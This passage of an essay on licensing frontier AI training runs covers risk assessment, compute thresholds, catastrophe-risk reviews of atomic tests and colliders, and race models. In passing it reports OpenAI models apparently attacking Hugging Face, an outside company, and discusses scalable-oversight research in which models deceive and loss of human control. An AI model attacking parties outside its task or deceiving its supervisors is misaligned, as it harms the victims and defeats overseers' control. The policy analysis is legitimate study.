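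A rocket launch, like a training run, is a single, expensive event that a company plans long in advance. Belfield expects only a few companies to carry out frontier training runs, each once or twice a year, so a regulator could examine every run. To license a commercial launch, the FAA requires, among other things, that the expected number of casualties among the public not exceed 0.0001. Analysts calculate this number by multiplying the probability of each kind of failure by the number of people it would hurt and adding up the results. If the only danger were a 1 per cent chance of an explosion that would hurt an average of 0.005 people, the total would be 0.00005, half the limit. The FAA can use such a rule because rockets have failed many times and falling debris obeys known physics, but a regulator of AI training would have no comparable record.

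Drug trials are one example of how to build up a record. An American company must apply before testing a new drug on people, and may begin after 30 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objects. The first trials are small, and their results determine whether larger ones follow. An AI regulator could similarly approve training in modest steps, with tests after each, which is close to what Collingridge recommended. But the drug already exists when the FDA first considers it, and the agency is deciding who may take it, so the comparison fits the internal use and release of a model better than the decision to create one.

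The 30-day rule would also protect developers from waiting indefinitely, as some American pathogen researchers may have done since 2025. But an overworked regulator could approve a dangerous run by missing the deadline.

### Would American courts allow it?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, and courts are especially suspicious of a *prior restraint*, a government order that blocks speech in advance. Courts have not settled whether training a model counts as speech. In 1996 a federal court in California sided with a researcher who objected to needing a licence for his encryption software, but the case never set a binding precedent.

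Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They expect courts to accept an approval system even if it affects protected speech, provided companies get fair procedures. Making AI research secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publishing it posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. That is difficult when the danger is a forecast.

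Fair procedures could, however, shift the burden of proof to the regulator. In Freedman v. Maryland, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly and prove that it could ban the film. If judges treated training the same way, a company would still have to file a safety case, but the regulator would have to justify a refusal. The Court has not required this for permit requirements that apply regardless of what people want to say, and a rule based on the amount of computing looks more like one of those.

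The need for authority from Congress is a more certain limit on the regulator. The Supreme Court expects Congress to clearly authorise agency decisions of great economic and political importance, so an agency could not safely rely on a broad reading of an old law to regulate training. Any of the three bills could grant new powers, but only those written into it. Mark and Scher consider slow rulemaking the largest obstacle to requiring approval, since AI could change considerably while officials were still drafting the rules.

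### Can a regulator judge the companies?

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the July version of the bill, lists many tasks for the new office, including licensing the private verifiers, setting rules for their reports, reviewing the thresholds, handling incident reports and advising on emergency orders. If the office were short of experts, it would tend to accept whatever the companies told it.

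Private verifiers would ease the shortage. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for mandatory vetting before release, considers both private verifiers and direct review by CAISI. But if developers could choose and pay their own verifiers, the lenient ones would get more business. The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators would avoid this problem and would learn the companies' methods by working alongside company staff. They would also depend on those companies for information, and perhaps for their next jobs.

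Large firms might also shape the rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes a leaked draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. He considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and thinks it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Belfield argues that regulation would not crush small competitors, because the threshold would exempt them and compliance would cost little compared with a frontier run. That seems right, but the regulator would then be dealing with the same few powerful companies year after year.

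The FAA's history with the supersonic airliner suggests that a regulator should be separate from anyone whose job is to promote the product. All three bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports.

### Thresholds and dangerous abilities without a large run

An approval law needs a simple rule for which training runs it covers, and the usual rule is a threshold on the amount of computing used. A fixed threshold goes out of date because researchers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less computing. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years at the slowest rate, or in about seven months at the fastest.

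Regulators can lower the threshold, and the EU's law lets the Commission do so without new legislation. But a lower threshold covers more companies and more harmless models, and eventually the dangerous training runs may be too small to find.

A general threshold also misses specialised models. A common estimate of the computation used in training is six times the number of parameters times the amount of training data. For the largest Evo 2 model, with 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, this gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, around a fortieth of the American threshold. The revoked executive order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have exceeded it, even though its developers had left the most worrying viruses out of the training data.

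A company can give a model some dangerous abilities without a new large training run, by improving a finished model with reinforcement learning or letting it work on each problem for longer. The July version of the FRONTIER Act counts the computing used in any substantial modification, which covers some reinforcement learning but not the extra time spent on each problem. The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth in capabilities would apply whatever caused the growth, but officials would have to measure capabilities instead of counting operations. Approval before training would therefore have to come with a second check before a company used an improved model internally.

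### What governments could lose by waiting

Barnett argues that a government that waits until the danger is clearer, as it might reasonably prefer to do, may by then have lost the ability to act. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt to advanced AI, but he also addresses the argument to governments that see no need for a halt today.

Barnett writes that a government seeking to restrain AI would need to ban training above a computing threshold, gather all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track newly made chips and restrict research that makes training cheaper. Rival countries would also have to be able to check one another's compliance. This is feasible while training takes enormous facilities and a few factories make nearly all the advanced chips.

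A dangerous model becomes much harder to control once somebody has trained it. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run, so governments would have to watch small computers as well as large data centres. No state could prove to another that it had deleted every copy, because the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary disk.

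Barnett lists fifteen ways of losing control and rates how reversible each is. Five are almost impossible to reverse: more efficient training methods, new approaches to AI that need far less computing, the development of a dangerous model, its release, and the release of AI systems that act on their own. Losing track of chips and letting society become dependent on AI are difficult to reverse. Weak enforcement and the political influence of AI companies are easier to correct. Collingridge thought late control was slow and expensive, but Barnett thinks it may be impossible in the five hardest cases.

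He admits that it may be impossible to know when the point of no return is near, and therefore recommends acting early. Measures that impose little burden and would be useful anyway are less open to the objection that the same reasoning would have justified action in any earlier year. For example, registering large groups of AI chips and tracking new ones would not stop any training, and would help governments enforce export controls. A registry would become less useful the longer governments waited, because smugglers could hide more chips in the meantime. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December 2026 members of Congress were already questioning Nvidia's chief executive about the diversion of its chips to China through a company called Megaspeed.

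The rest of Barnett's plan would require larger sacrifices. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to develop another that causes catastrophic harm directly. He assumes that existing models fall short of this, so people could keep using them. METR's findings about AI's part in Anthropic's research make this assumption look weaker. If current models are close to meeting his definition, preserving the option to restrain AI would mean refusing to train their successors now, and governments could no longer treat it as a minor precaution. The First Amendment's protection of academic work would also be an obstacle to restricting research on efficient training. An unsure government could still start with the chip registry and a duty to give notice of large training runs, since neither requires it to decide yet whether any run is too dangerous.

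## Deciding when the risk cannot be measured

A regulator with the power to refuse a training run would have to decide how much risk is too much. Physicists faced the same problem before the first atomic test in 1945 and before they started two particle colliders, and each time they tried to work out whether the experiment could destroy the world.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb could make the nitrogen in the air fuse. If fusion released enough heat to keep itself going, it might burn the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took the idea to Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe did the calculations and found such a reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled to Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. In a later, fuller analysis, Emil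 Konopinski and others assumed that nitrogen nuclei react more readily than anyone thought likely, and still found that hot air would radiate energy away faster than fusion could supply it.

In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton had told her he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see where this number came from, because Konopinski's analysis gives reasons why the reaction would die out but no probability. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, since he never corrected Buck. Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, but in 2000 he suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up. Other sources give different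 figures, with Horgan reporting one in three million and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reporting three in 100,000, about ninety times as high.

If Compton did say it, the most interesting part is the limit he was willing to accept. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Bethe also recalled that Compton never saw the calculations and kept worrying after the physicists at Los Alamos had stopped, so a correct assessment had not convinced one of the people in charge.

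### The collider reviews

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. The physicist Frank Wilczek publicly dismissed the fear that it might make a black hole, but said collisions might produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing particles called strange quarks. He called this possibility "speculative but quite respectable". A negatively charged strangelet could attract ordinary nuclei and convert them until it had consumed the Earth. Wilczek thought such a disaster was not plausible. The press reported on it anyway, and the laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009).

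*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the revised version of the report by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, describes four conditions that a disaster would require. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last, the collider would have to make them, and they would have to be negatively charged. The reviewers considered each condition unlikely. They also pointed out that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter.

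A second group, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, used the observed rate of exploding stars to set an upper bound on the risk. They concluded in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that the experiments were safe "beyond reasonable doubt". Their main bound was two in 100 million over ten years. Kent multiplied this by the world's six billion people and got 120 expected deaths. He doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula called the multiplication "absurd".

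However, a bound is the highest risk that the evidence allows, not an estimate of the true risk, which may be zero, as Kent accepts. He complained that physicists had offered the bounds as sufficient reassurance. The first version of the Brookhaven report described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The revised version, issued after Kent objected, omits this phrase and leaves open what risk would be acceptable. By then, as Kent understands it, the government had authorised the experiments, partly on the basis of the first version.

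CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had the safety of its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) reviewed in 2003 and again in 2008. The second review, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues' *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth. The Earth's survival alone does not show that the LHC is safe, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass straight through the planet, while one made in a head-on collision could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues therefore also cited the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes.

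In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Johnson (2017) is suspicious of how often the safety reasoning changed. In 1999 physicists gave assurances that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might make one under certain assumptions. CERN concluded in a 2003 report that any black hole would quickly evaporate, but no experiment had confirmed such evaporation, and in 2004 one of the theory's pioneers questioned it. The argument about stars followed in 2008. Two years later John Ellis, one of the reviewers, told *Physics World* that the safety reviews were a "foregone conclusion".

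Johnson's criticism goes slightly too far. He writes that CERN stopped relying on evaporation, but the 2008 review still uses it and adds the other arguments in case black holes do not evaporate. He also places all five reviewers in CERN's theory division, although the title page lists one at an institute in Moscow. But he is right that experts without a stake were scarce, since about half the world's particle physicists used CERN for their research. Both reviews came when the machines were nearly finished. Kent wanted society to agree on acceptable limits on risk and do the research well before anyone planned a risky experiment.

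### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, found a more general problem with such reviews. When experts calculate that a disaster has a one in a billion chance, they give its probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. The overall probability also has to include the cases where it isn't. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

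P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the calculated risk is one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we put the chance of a serious flaw at one in a thousand. Disaster seems unlikely even if there is a flaw, so we put that chance at one in a thousand too. The risk if the argument is sound then adds about one in a billion to the total, and the risk if it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the experts' report, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake.

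One in a thousand is not an especially pessimistic guess. One analysis of medical journals estimated that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. In hospitals, 1 to 2 per cent of doses are wrong, even though lives depend on them. Johnson notes that a magnet at the LHC itself exploded during a 2007 test because of a simple design error that four engineering reviews had missed.

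Ord and colleagues divide possible errors into those in the theory, the model and the calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody in his day knew that radioactivity heated it. The designers of the American bomb tested in March 1954 understood the theory but left one reaction of lithium out of their model, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. Longer arguments are also more likely to contain an error. The argument for the bound by Dar, De Rújula and Heinz has around 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives about a 0.3 per cent chance that something is wrong.

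The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the RHIC argument in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. People can only live on a planet that has survived, so they would find that the Earth had survived even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected calculation still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

The formula's weak point is the risk of disaster if the argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to estimate. Jaffe and colleagues noted that the odd assumptions needed to defeat the evidence from the Moon would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. If the risk given a flaw is also one in a billion, the total doesn't change. Ord and colleagues agree that the number is very uncertain, but think anyone who wants to proceed should have to justify a low estimate. For example, if society would accept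 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC and the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they thought nobody had made a case that it was.

They also considered whether their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They answered that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world. Even if we are 90 per cent sure that their method is wrong, the one in a billion estimate still rises to about one in 10 million.

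A risk assessment is more reliable when several separate arguments support it. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The 2008 work on the LHC used three arguments in sequence, each covering the case where the previous one failed. But arguments that rely on the same theory can fail together, so the real improvement is usually smaller.

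### Tegmark's call for a Compton constant

In May 2025 Tegmark asked AI companies to follow the example of Compton's colleagues by each calculating the *Compton constant*, the probability that people would lose control of a superintelligence. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that his own calculation gave a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. PC Gamer quoted him as saying, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'." He also hoped that a shared method would create political pressure to act on the results.

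*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, which Tegmark wrote with colleagues, suggests one way to do it. The paper studies an arrangement in which trusted models supervise somewhat stronger ones, which then supervise stronger ones still. The researchers measured how the supervisor's chance of winning changes with the difference in ability, so that they could extrapolate to systems nobody has built. They admit that their tests were simplified and that the models deceived because they were instructed to. The constant also covers only one attempt at control. If each attempt carried a 1 per cent risk of losing control, the chance of staying in control through 100 attempts would be only 37 per cent.

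The comparison with 1945 makes AI risk assessment look better founded than it is. Konopinski's group could work from the well-understood forces between nuclei, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of what goals a trained model will have or how it will behave. If there is an even chance that the reasoning behind the 90 per cent figure is wrong, and we have no idea of the risk in that case, the formula gives a total between 45 and 95 per cent. If the reasoning has only a one in ten chance of being sound, the range is 9 to 99 per cent, which rules out very little.

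But the exercise could still be useful, because a company would have to write down its assumptions and outsiders could challenge them. The formula also gives reason to doubt reassuring figures, since a company that claimed a one in a million risk from a training run would in effect be claiming that its safety case almost certainly had no serious mistakes.

### What developers can forecast before training

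Developers can forecast some things about a model fairly well. As they increase computing power and data together, a model's errors in predicting text tend to fall along a smooth curve. Suppose a developer trains three small models, each with ten times the computing power of the last, and the avoidable part of the error falls from 1.00 to 0.80 to 0.64. Each step removes a fifth of the remainder, so the developer would expect about 0.51 and then 0.41 from the next two models. OpenAI's proposed limits on perplexity rely on this curve.

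Forecasting what the model will be able to do is harder. In a hacking task with 100 steps, where one mistake ruins the attempt, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will finish about one attempt in 38,000, and testers will probably conclude that it can't do the task. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish 37 per cent of attempts. The dangerous ability seems to appear suddenly, even though the model's skill at each step has improved steadily. Testers can reduce the surprise by scoring single steps, provided they know in advance which steps matter.

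Forecasts from small models can also fail when an effect grows with model size. In the 2026 study of protein models by Maiwald and colleagues, removing viral data had a greater effect on larger models, so a test on small ones would have underestimated it. Computing power is also an unreliable guide to ability over time. Barnett's figures show that estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient vary widely, so a regulator could not say how much more capable a model trained with the same amount of computing would be a year later.

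Behaviour is even harder to predict. OpenAI was testing its models for hacking skill before the Hugging Face incident, so it expected them to have some of that skill, but it evidently did not expect them to attack an outside company.

Before training, an assessor can therefore have a good idea of how well a planned model will predict text, a rough idea of its skill at tasks that earlier models can partly do, and very little idea of what new abilities it will have or what it will try to do. These forecasts are best when the planned model is only slightly larger than the last one.

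### A worked decision

A poor assessment can still be worth having. Suppose a project has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and will bring a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous. Building it now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 on average. Not building is worth 0, so without more information it is better not to build.

Now suppose an assessment costs 1, catches 80 per cent of dangerous projects and wrongly stops 10 per cent of safe ones.

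| Outcome | Probability | Payoff | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, and passes | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 10 | 8.1 |
| Safe, but stopped | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous, and stopped | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous, but passes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | −100 | −2 |

The contributions add up to 6.1, or 5.1 after subtracting the cost. If the assessment catches only a share *d* of dangerous projects, its value is 10*d* − 2.9, so it is better than refusing outright if it catches more than 29 per cent of them.

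The 10 per cent figure doesn't have to be accurate either. If the chance of danger is *q*, building now is worth 10 − 110*q* and assessing first is worth 8 − 29*q*. Assessing first is the best choice for any risk between about 2.5 and 28 per cent. Experts who put the risk at 5 per cent and experts who put it at 20 per cent should therefore both choose to assess first, even though they would disagree about building now.

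The size of the disaster matters more. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, the same assessment is worth −12.9, and it would have to catch about 93 per cent of dangerous projects to beat refusing. People who disagree about whether to test AI models or halt them may therefore agree on how good the tests are but not on how bad the worst outcome would be. The loss from human extinction depends heavily on whether one counts future generations.

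### Four ways to decide

The worked decision used *expected value*, which means choosing the option with the best average result. The alternatives are *precaution*, which means erring on the side of safety when the evidence is uncertain, a *fixed risk limit*, and a *burden of proof* on the builder. Under all four rules, nobody should build this project now, but the rules give different answers for a project that has passed the assessment. Such a project still has a 2.4 per cent chance of being dangerous, because out of every 100 projects assessed, 83 would pass and 2 of those would be dangerous.

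| Rule | Build now, at 10 per cent risk? | Build after a pass, at 2.4 per cent? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | No, the average is −1 | Yes, the average is about 7.3 |
| Strict precaution | No | No, disaster is still possible |
| Fixed limit of 1 per cent | No | No |
| Fixed limit of 5 per cent | No | Yes |
| Burden of proof on the builder | No | Depends on what counts as proof |

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save you five minutes by jumping a rising drawbridge, with a 1 per cent chance of killing you and your family. No sensible person would accept. Expected value also favours refusing, because a passenger with 40 years left to live would lose almost five months on average to save five minutes, so the example doesn't favour one rule over another. The rules give different answers when the benefits are also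 very large, as AI companies believe theirs are.

Under strict precaution, an assessment can change the decision only if it removes all doubt, so there would be little reason to pay for one. Johnson cites a milder version, a 1980 US Supreme Court ruling that a safety agency could make conservative assumptions about what causes cancer and risk protecting people too much. In the worked example, an agency that followed this approach would use the experts' highest estimate, 20 per cent. The assessment would still be worth 2.2, because its findings could change the decision.

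Fixed limits already exist for smaller hazards. Kent describes a British rule for nuclear waste under which the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people could not exceed one in a million. Applied consistently to an accident that would kill the whole population, the rule implies a limit of about one in 10^15 a year, or one in 10^22 if future generations are counted. The American limit for rocket launches is 0.0001 expected casualties, which implies a maximum probability of about one in 80 trillion for an event that would kill eight billion people.

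Ord and colleagues' reasoning implies that almost no argument could establish a figure that low, so a limit derived this way would usually amount to strict precaution. Kent thinks it is too early to assume that strict limits would halt progress, and says further research could have tightened the RHIC bounds considerably. A looser limit would be practical, but someone would have to defend telling the public that, for example, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe is acceptable. The main advantage of any fixed limit is that officials can set it before they know which project it will stop. A published risk limit is also harder to loosen than the specifications of the American supersonic airliner were.

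A burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In its 2023 letter calling for a pause, the Future of Life Institute argued that developers should build powerful AI only once people were confident that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable. This rule doesn't depend on a number that nobody can measure. But it leaves open how much confidence is enough, and it becomes a ban if the only way to get the proof is to build the technology, as may be true of mirror life.

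For a training run, a burden of proof with written criteria seems the most workable of the four, because a regulator can check whether a company has met a criterion but can't check a claimed probability of catastrophe. Expected value is still useful for the smaller question of whether a proposed test is good enough to be worth the delay.

### Learning by building and learning by waiting

All these rules treat the decision as a single yes or no. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) instead ask how fast a regulator should let a company proceed when everyone is still learning. They distinguish learning by doing, which comes from scaling the technology up, from learning by waiting, which comes with time. Scaling up is risky because nobody can undo it, but waiting delays the benefits. Some facts require both kinds of learning, such as a side effect that appears only at a large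 scale and after several years.

In their model, the technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows which at the start. The further the company scales it, the more society gains if it is good or loses if it is bad. In each period the company can keep the technology at its current scale or scale it further, but can't scale it back. The company is more willing to take risks than society is, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. It also knows at least as much as the regulator.

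The regulator first works out what it would do if it controlled the technology and had only its own information. This gives a maximum level for each period, which changes as evidence arrives. The regulator makes this the legal cap and lets the company act freely below it. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an *adaptive speed limit*.

Their first theorem is that no policy guarantees society a better worst-case result than the cap, whatever the company knows and however keen on risk it is. If the company knows only what the regulator knows, no policy can do better than the regulator's own plan. The harder part of the proof shows that the cap never does worse than that plan. A company might go slower than the cap allows because it has learned something worrying, but since it likes risk more than society does, society would also want to slow down if it knew the same thing.

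The second theorem shows that, when there is a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both provides this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it. Other schemes of taxes and payments can provide the same guarantee, but at some point the regulator would do better by changing them, and a company that expected the change would act on that expectation.

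These results rest on strong assumptions:

- The regulator can see how far the company has scaled the technology and can enforce the cap completely.
- There is one company, with no rival outside the regulator's reach.
- Harm grows smoothly with scale. A technology that is useful up to a threshold and disastrous beyond it does not fit the model, although most AI safety frameworks assume something like that.
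- The regulator starts with a probability that the technology is bad, and knows how much society would gain or lose.

The last of these limits how much the theorem helps when the risk cannot be measured. The regulator no longer has to know the company's secrets or motives, but it still needs its own estimate of the danger to set the cap.

Koh and Sanguanmoo add that their approach works if waiting gives researchers time to make a bad technology safe, which strengthens the case for going slowly. But in June 2026 they wrote that the 2023 call for a pause had been premature, because more powerful models had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. Three months later, Amodei cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason to slow down. An adaptive cap is meant to tighten after news like that. Anthropic's 14-day wait is simpler, since it lasts the same time whatever staff discover.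 The limits on growth in the SAFE AI Act draft would be closer to an adaptive cap if the government's evaluators revised them as they learned.

### When small steps beat a single verdict

The project from the worked decision can show when building in steps is worthwhile. Suppose the company first builds the project at a tenth of full size, with a tenth of the benefit or harm, and learns as much from this as it did from the assessment. The company then either expands the project or keeps it at that size permanently.

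A dangerous project is now worth −10 if the small version reveals the danger and −100 if it doesn't, for an average of −28. The project has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, so this contributes −2.8 to the expected value. A safe project is worth 10 if it expands and 1 if a false alarm keeps it small, for an average of 9.1, which contributes 8.19. The total is about 5.4, slightly more than the 5.1 from the separate assessment. But if even the small version can cause the whole disaster, the total drops to about −1.8, and refusing the project is better.

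So capped steps are better than a single verdict when people could survive a mistake at any step, each step provides information about the next, and the regulator can still stop the next one. A mirror bacterium fails the first condition because a single escaped culture might spread without limit. Its cap in the model should therefore stay at zero, which amounts to refusal. In the view of Oppenheimer's committee, the hydrogen bomb failed the second condition because only a full test would show whether a design worked.

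AI training fits better, because companies build models in generations and each one helps them forecast the next. Collingridge also advises proceeding in steps when nobody can foresee a technology's harms. The fit is imperfect because a thief can copy the weights of any generation, and a dangerous ability could appear suddenly between one step and the next. A regulator could allow for sudden changes in ability by tying the size of the permitted step to the developer's forecasting record. A company whose last three models did roughly what it predicted could take a larger step than one whose latest model had surprised it.

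## Deciding when a rival may build it anyway

Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit assumes a single company with no rival beyond the regulator's reach. The governments that decided on the hydrogen bomb and the supersonic airliner had rivals, and so do today's AI companies. In each case, people who wanted to go ahead argued that a rival would build the technology if their own side did not.

### What the argument assumes

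The argument has four premises:

- The rival can build the technology.
- The rival will build it if we don't.
- Building it ourselves would stop the rival, or at least offset the harm.
- The rival's version would be worse for us than our own.

Rivals were often able and willing to build the technology in question, but there is little sign that building it ever stopped them. When Truman was deciding on the hydrogen bomb, he asked only whether the Russians could build one. They could and did, and American work did not stop them. York thought American atomic bombs would have offset a Soviet lead. Britain and France built a supersonic airliner, but Concorde did the United States little harm. A Chinese company sold blinding lasers, but American ones would not have protected American pilots from them. Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, and having one would not protect against another.

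With AI, too, the argument usually rests on the rival being able and willing to build it, as in Amodei's warning about authoritarian states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Elon Musk has suggested he takes part in the race because it would happen even without him. Even if Musk is right and his refusal would achieve nothing, it doesn't follow that taking part achieves anything.

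### The worked decision with a rival

In the earlier example, a project had a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and we would gain 10 if it was safe and lose 100 if it was dangerous. Now suppose a rival could build its own version with the same risk. If only the rival builds and its project is safe, we gain just 2, because the rival takes most of the benefit. If both build and both projects are safe, we gain 6, halfway between 10 and 2. The two risks are independent, so the chance that both projects are safe is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. We lose 100 whether one project is dangerous or both are.

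| Who builds | Calculation | Value to us |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No benefit and no risk | 0 |
| Only we do | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 | −1 |
| Only the rival does | 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 100 | −8.2 |
| Both | 0.81 × 6 − 0.19 × 100 | −14.1 |

First suppose that building it ourselves stops the rival. Building is then worth −1 whatever the rival intended. If the rival would otherwise build with probability *p*, refusing is worth −8.2*p*. Building is therefore better once *p* exceeds 1 ÷ 8.2, or about 12 per cent. This threshold is low, which helps to explain why the argument persuades people.

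If our building doesn't stop the rival, refusing is better even when the rival is certain to build, because refusing is worth −8.2 and building is worth −14.1. Joining in gives us a share of the benefit but adds a second chance of disaster. If the rival is otherwise certain to build and our building stops it with probability *s*, building is worth −*s* − 14.14(1 − *s*). This is better than refusing only if *s* is above about 45 per cent.

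The conclusion changes little if the rival is more careless. If its project has a 20 per cent risk and it builds alone, the expected value to us is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 100 = −18.4, so stopping it matters more. But if we build too, the value falls to 0.72 × 6 − 0.28 × 100 = −23.7. The rival's carelessness is therefore a reason to build only if building would stop the rival or make it more careful.

The result depends on the two risks being separate. If the danger lies in the technology itself, so that both projects are safe or both are dangerous, joining is worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 100 = −4.6, which is better than the −8.2 from staying out. If Amodei is right that the risks of AI depend on how developers build it, the two risks are more separate. On these numbers that counts against joining, unless a careful company makes its rivals more careful too, as his "race to the top" is meant to do. In the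 example, it would have to cut the rival's risk from 10 per cent to below about 3.8 per cent. At 3 per cent, both projects are safe with probability 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.873, and joining is worth 0.873 × 6 − 0.127 × 100 = −7.5, slightly better than staying out.

Companies may race even when these numbers say they shouldn't, because they don't bear the whole loss. Suppose a company counts a disaster as −30 instead of −100:

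- Building alone is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6.
- Leaving the rival to build alone is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 30 = −1.2.
- Both building is worth 0.81 × 6 − 0.19 × 30 = −0.84.

Each company now does better by building, whatever its rival does, but both are worse off if both build than if neither does. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, the comparison Axios makes in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One remedy is to make companies bear more of the loss, and another is an agreement that restrains both.

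### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

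A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus its *enmity*. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model then finds the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own. For an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
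|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Two teams that know nothing each expect to win half the time. If one of them cuts its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.005. But the cut also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases where that team wins, an expected loss of 0.005. These cancel out, so neither team has a reason to cut safety.

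A team that knows it is weak can hope to win only by taking risks. With two teams, each team's equilibrium safety level is half its capability. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3, which leaves a 33 per cent chance of disaster.

When everyone's capability is known, the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead, because a rival close behind could otherwise overtake it by cutting corners. A leader that is 1 or more ahead can be completely safe, but one that is 0.2 ahead runs an 80 per cent risk. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 42 per cent.

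Knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own if enmity is low and skill matters little compared with risk-taking (a low μ). A team that hardly minds losing won't take large risks to catch up, so the leader can act safely even with a small lead. With two teams, an enmity of 0.2 and a μ of 0.5, the risk of disaster is 35 per cent when capabilities are public and 72 per cent when they are private.

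Armstrong and colleagues call the model simple and suggest refinements, such as uncertain information and different levels of enmity between teams. The percentages depend on values of μ and enmity that nobody can measure, so the direction of each effect is more useful than its size. The teams in the model also choose only once and cannot make agreements. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* objected that a system needs some safety to work at all, so cutting it might not help developers win. That is a fair point about reliability, but a system can work well enough to sell and still be dangerous.

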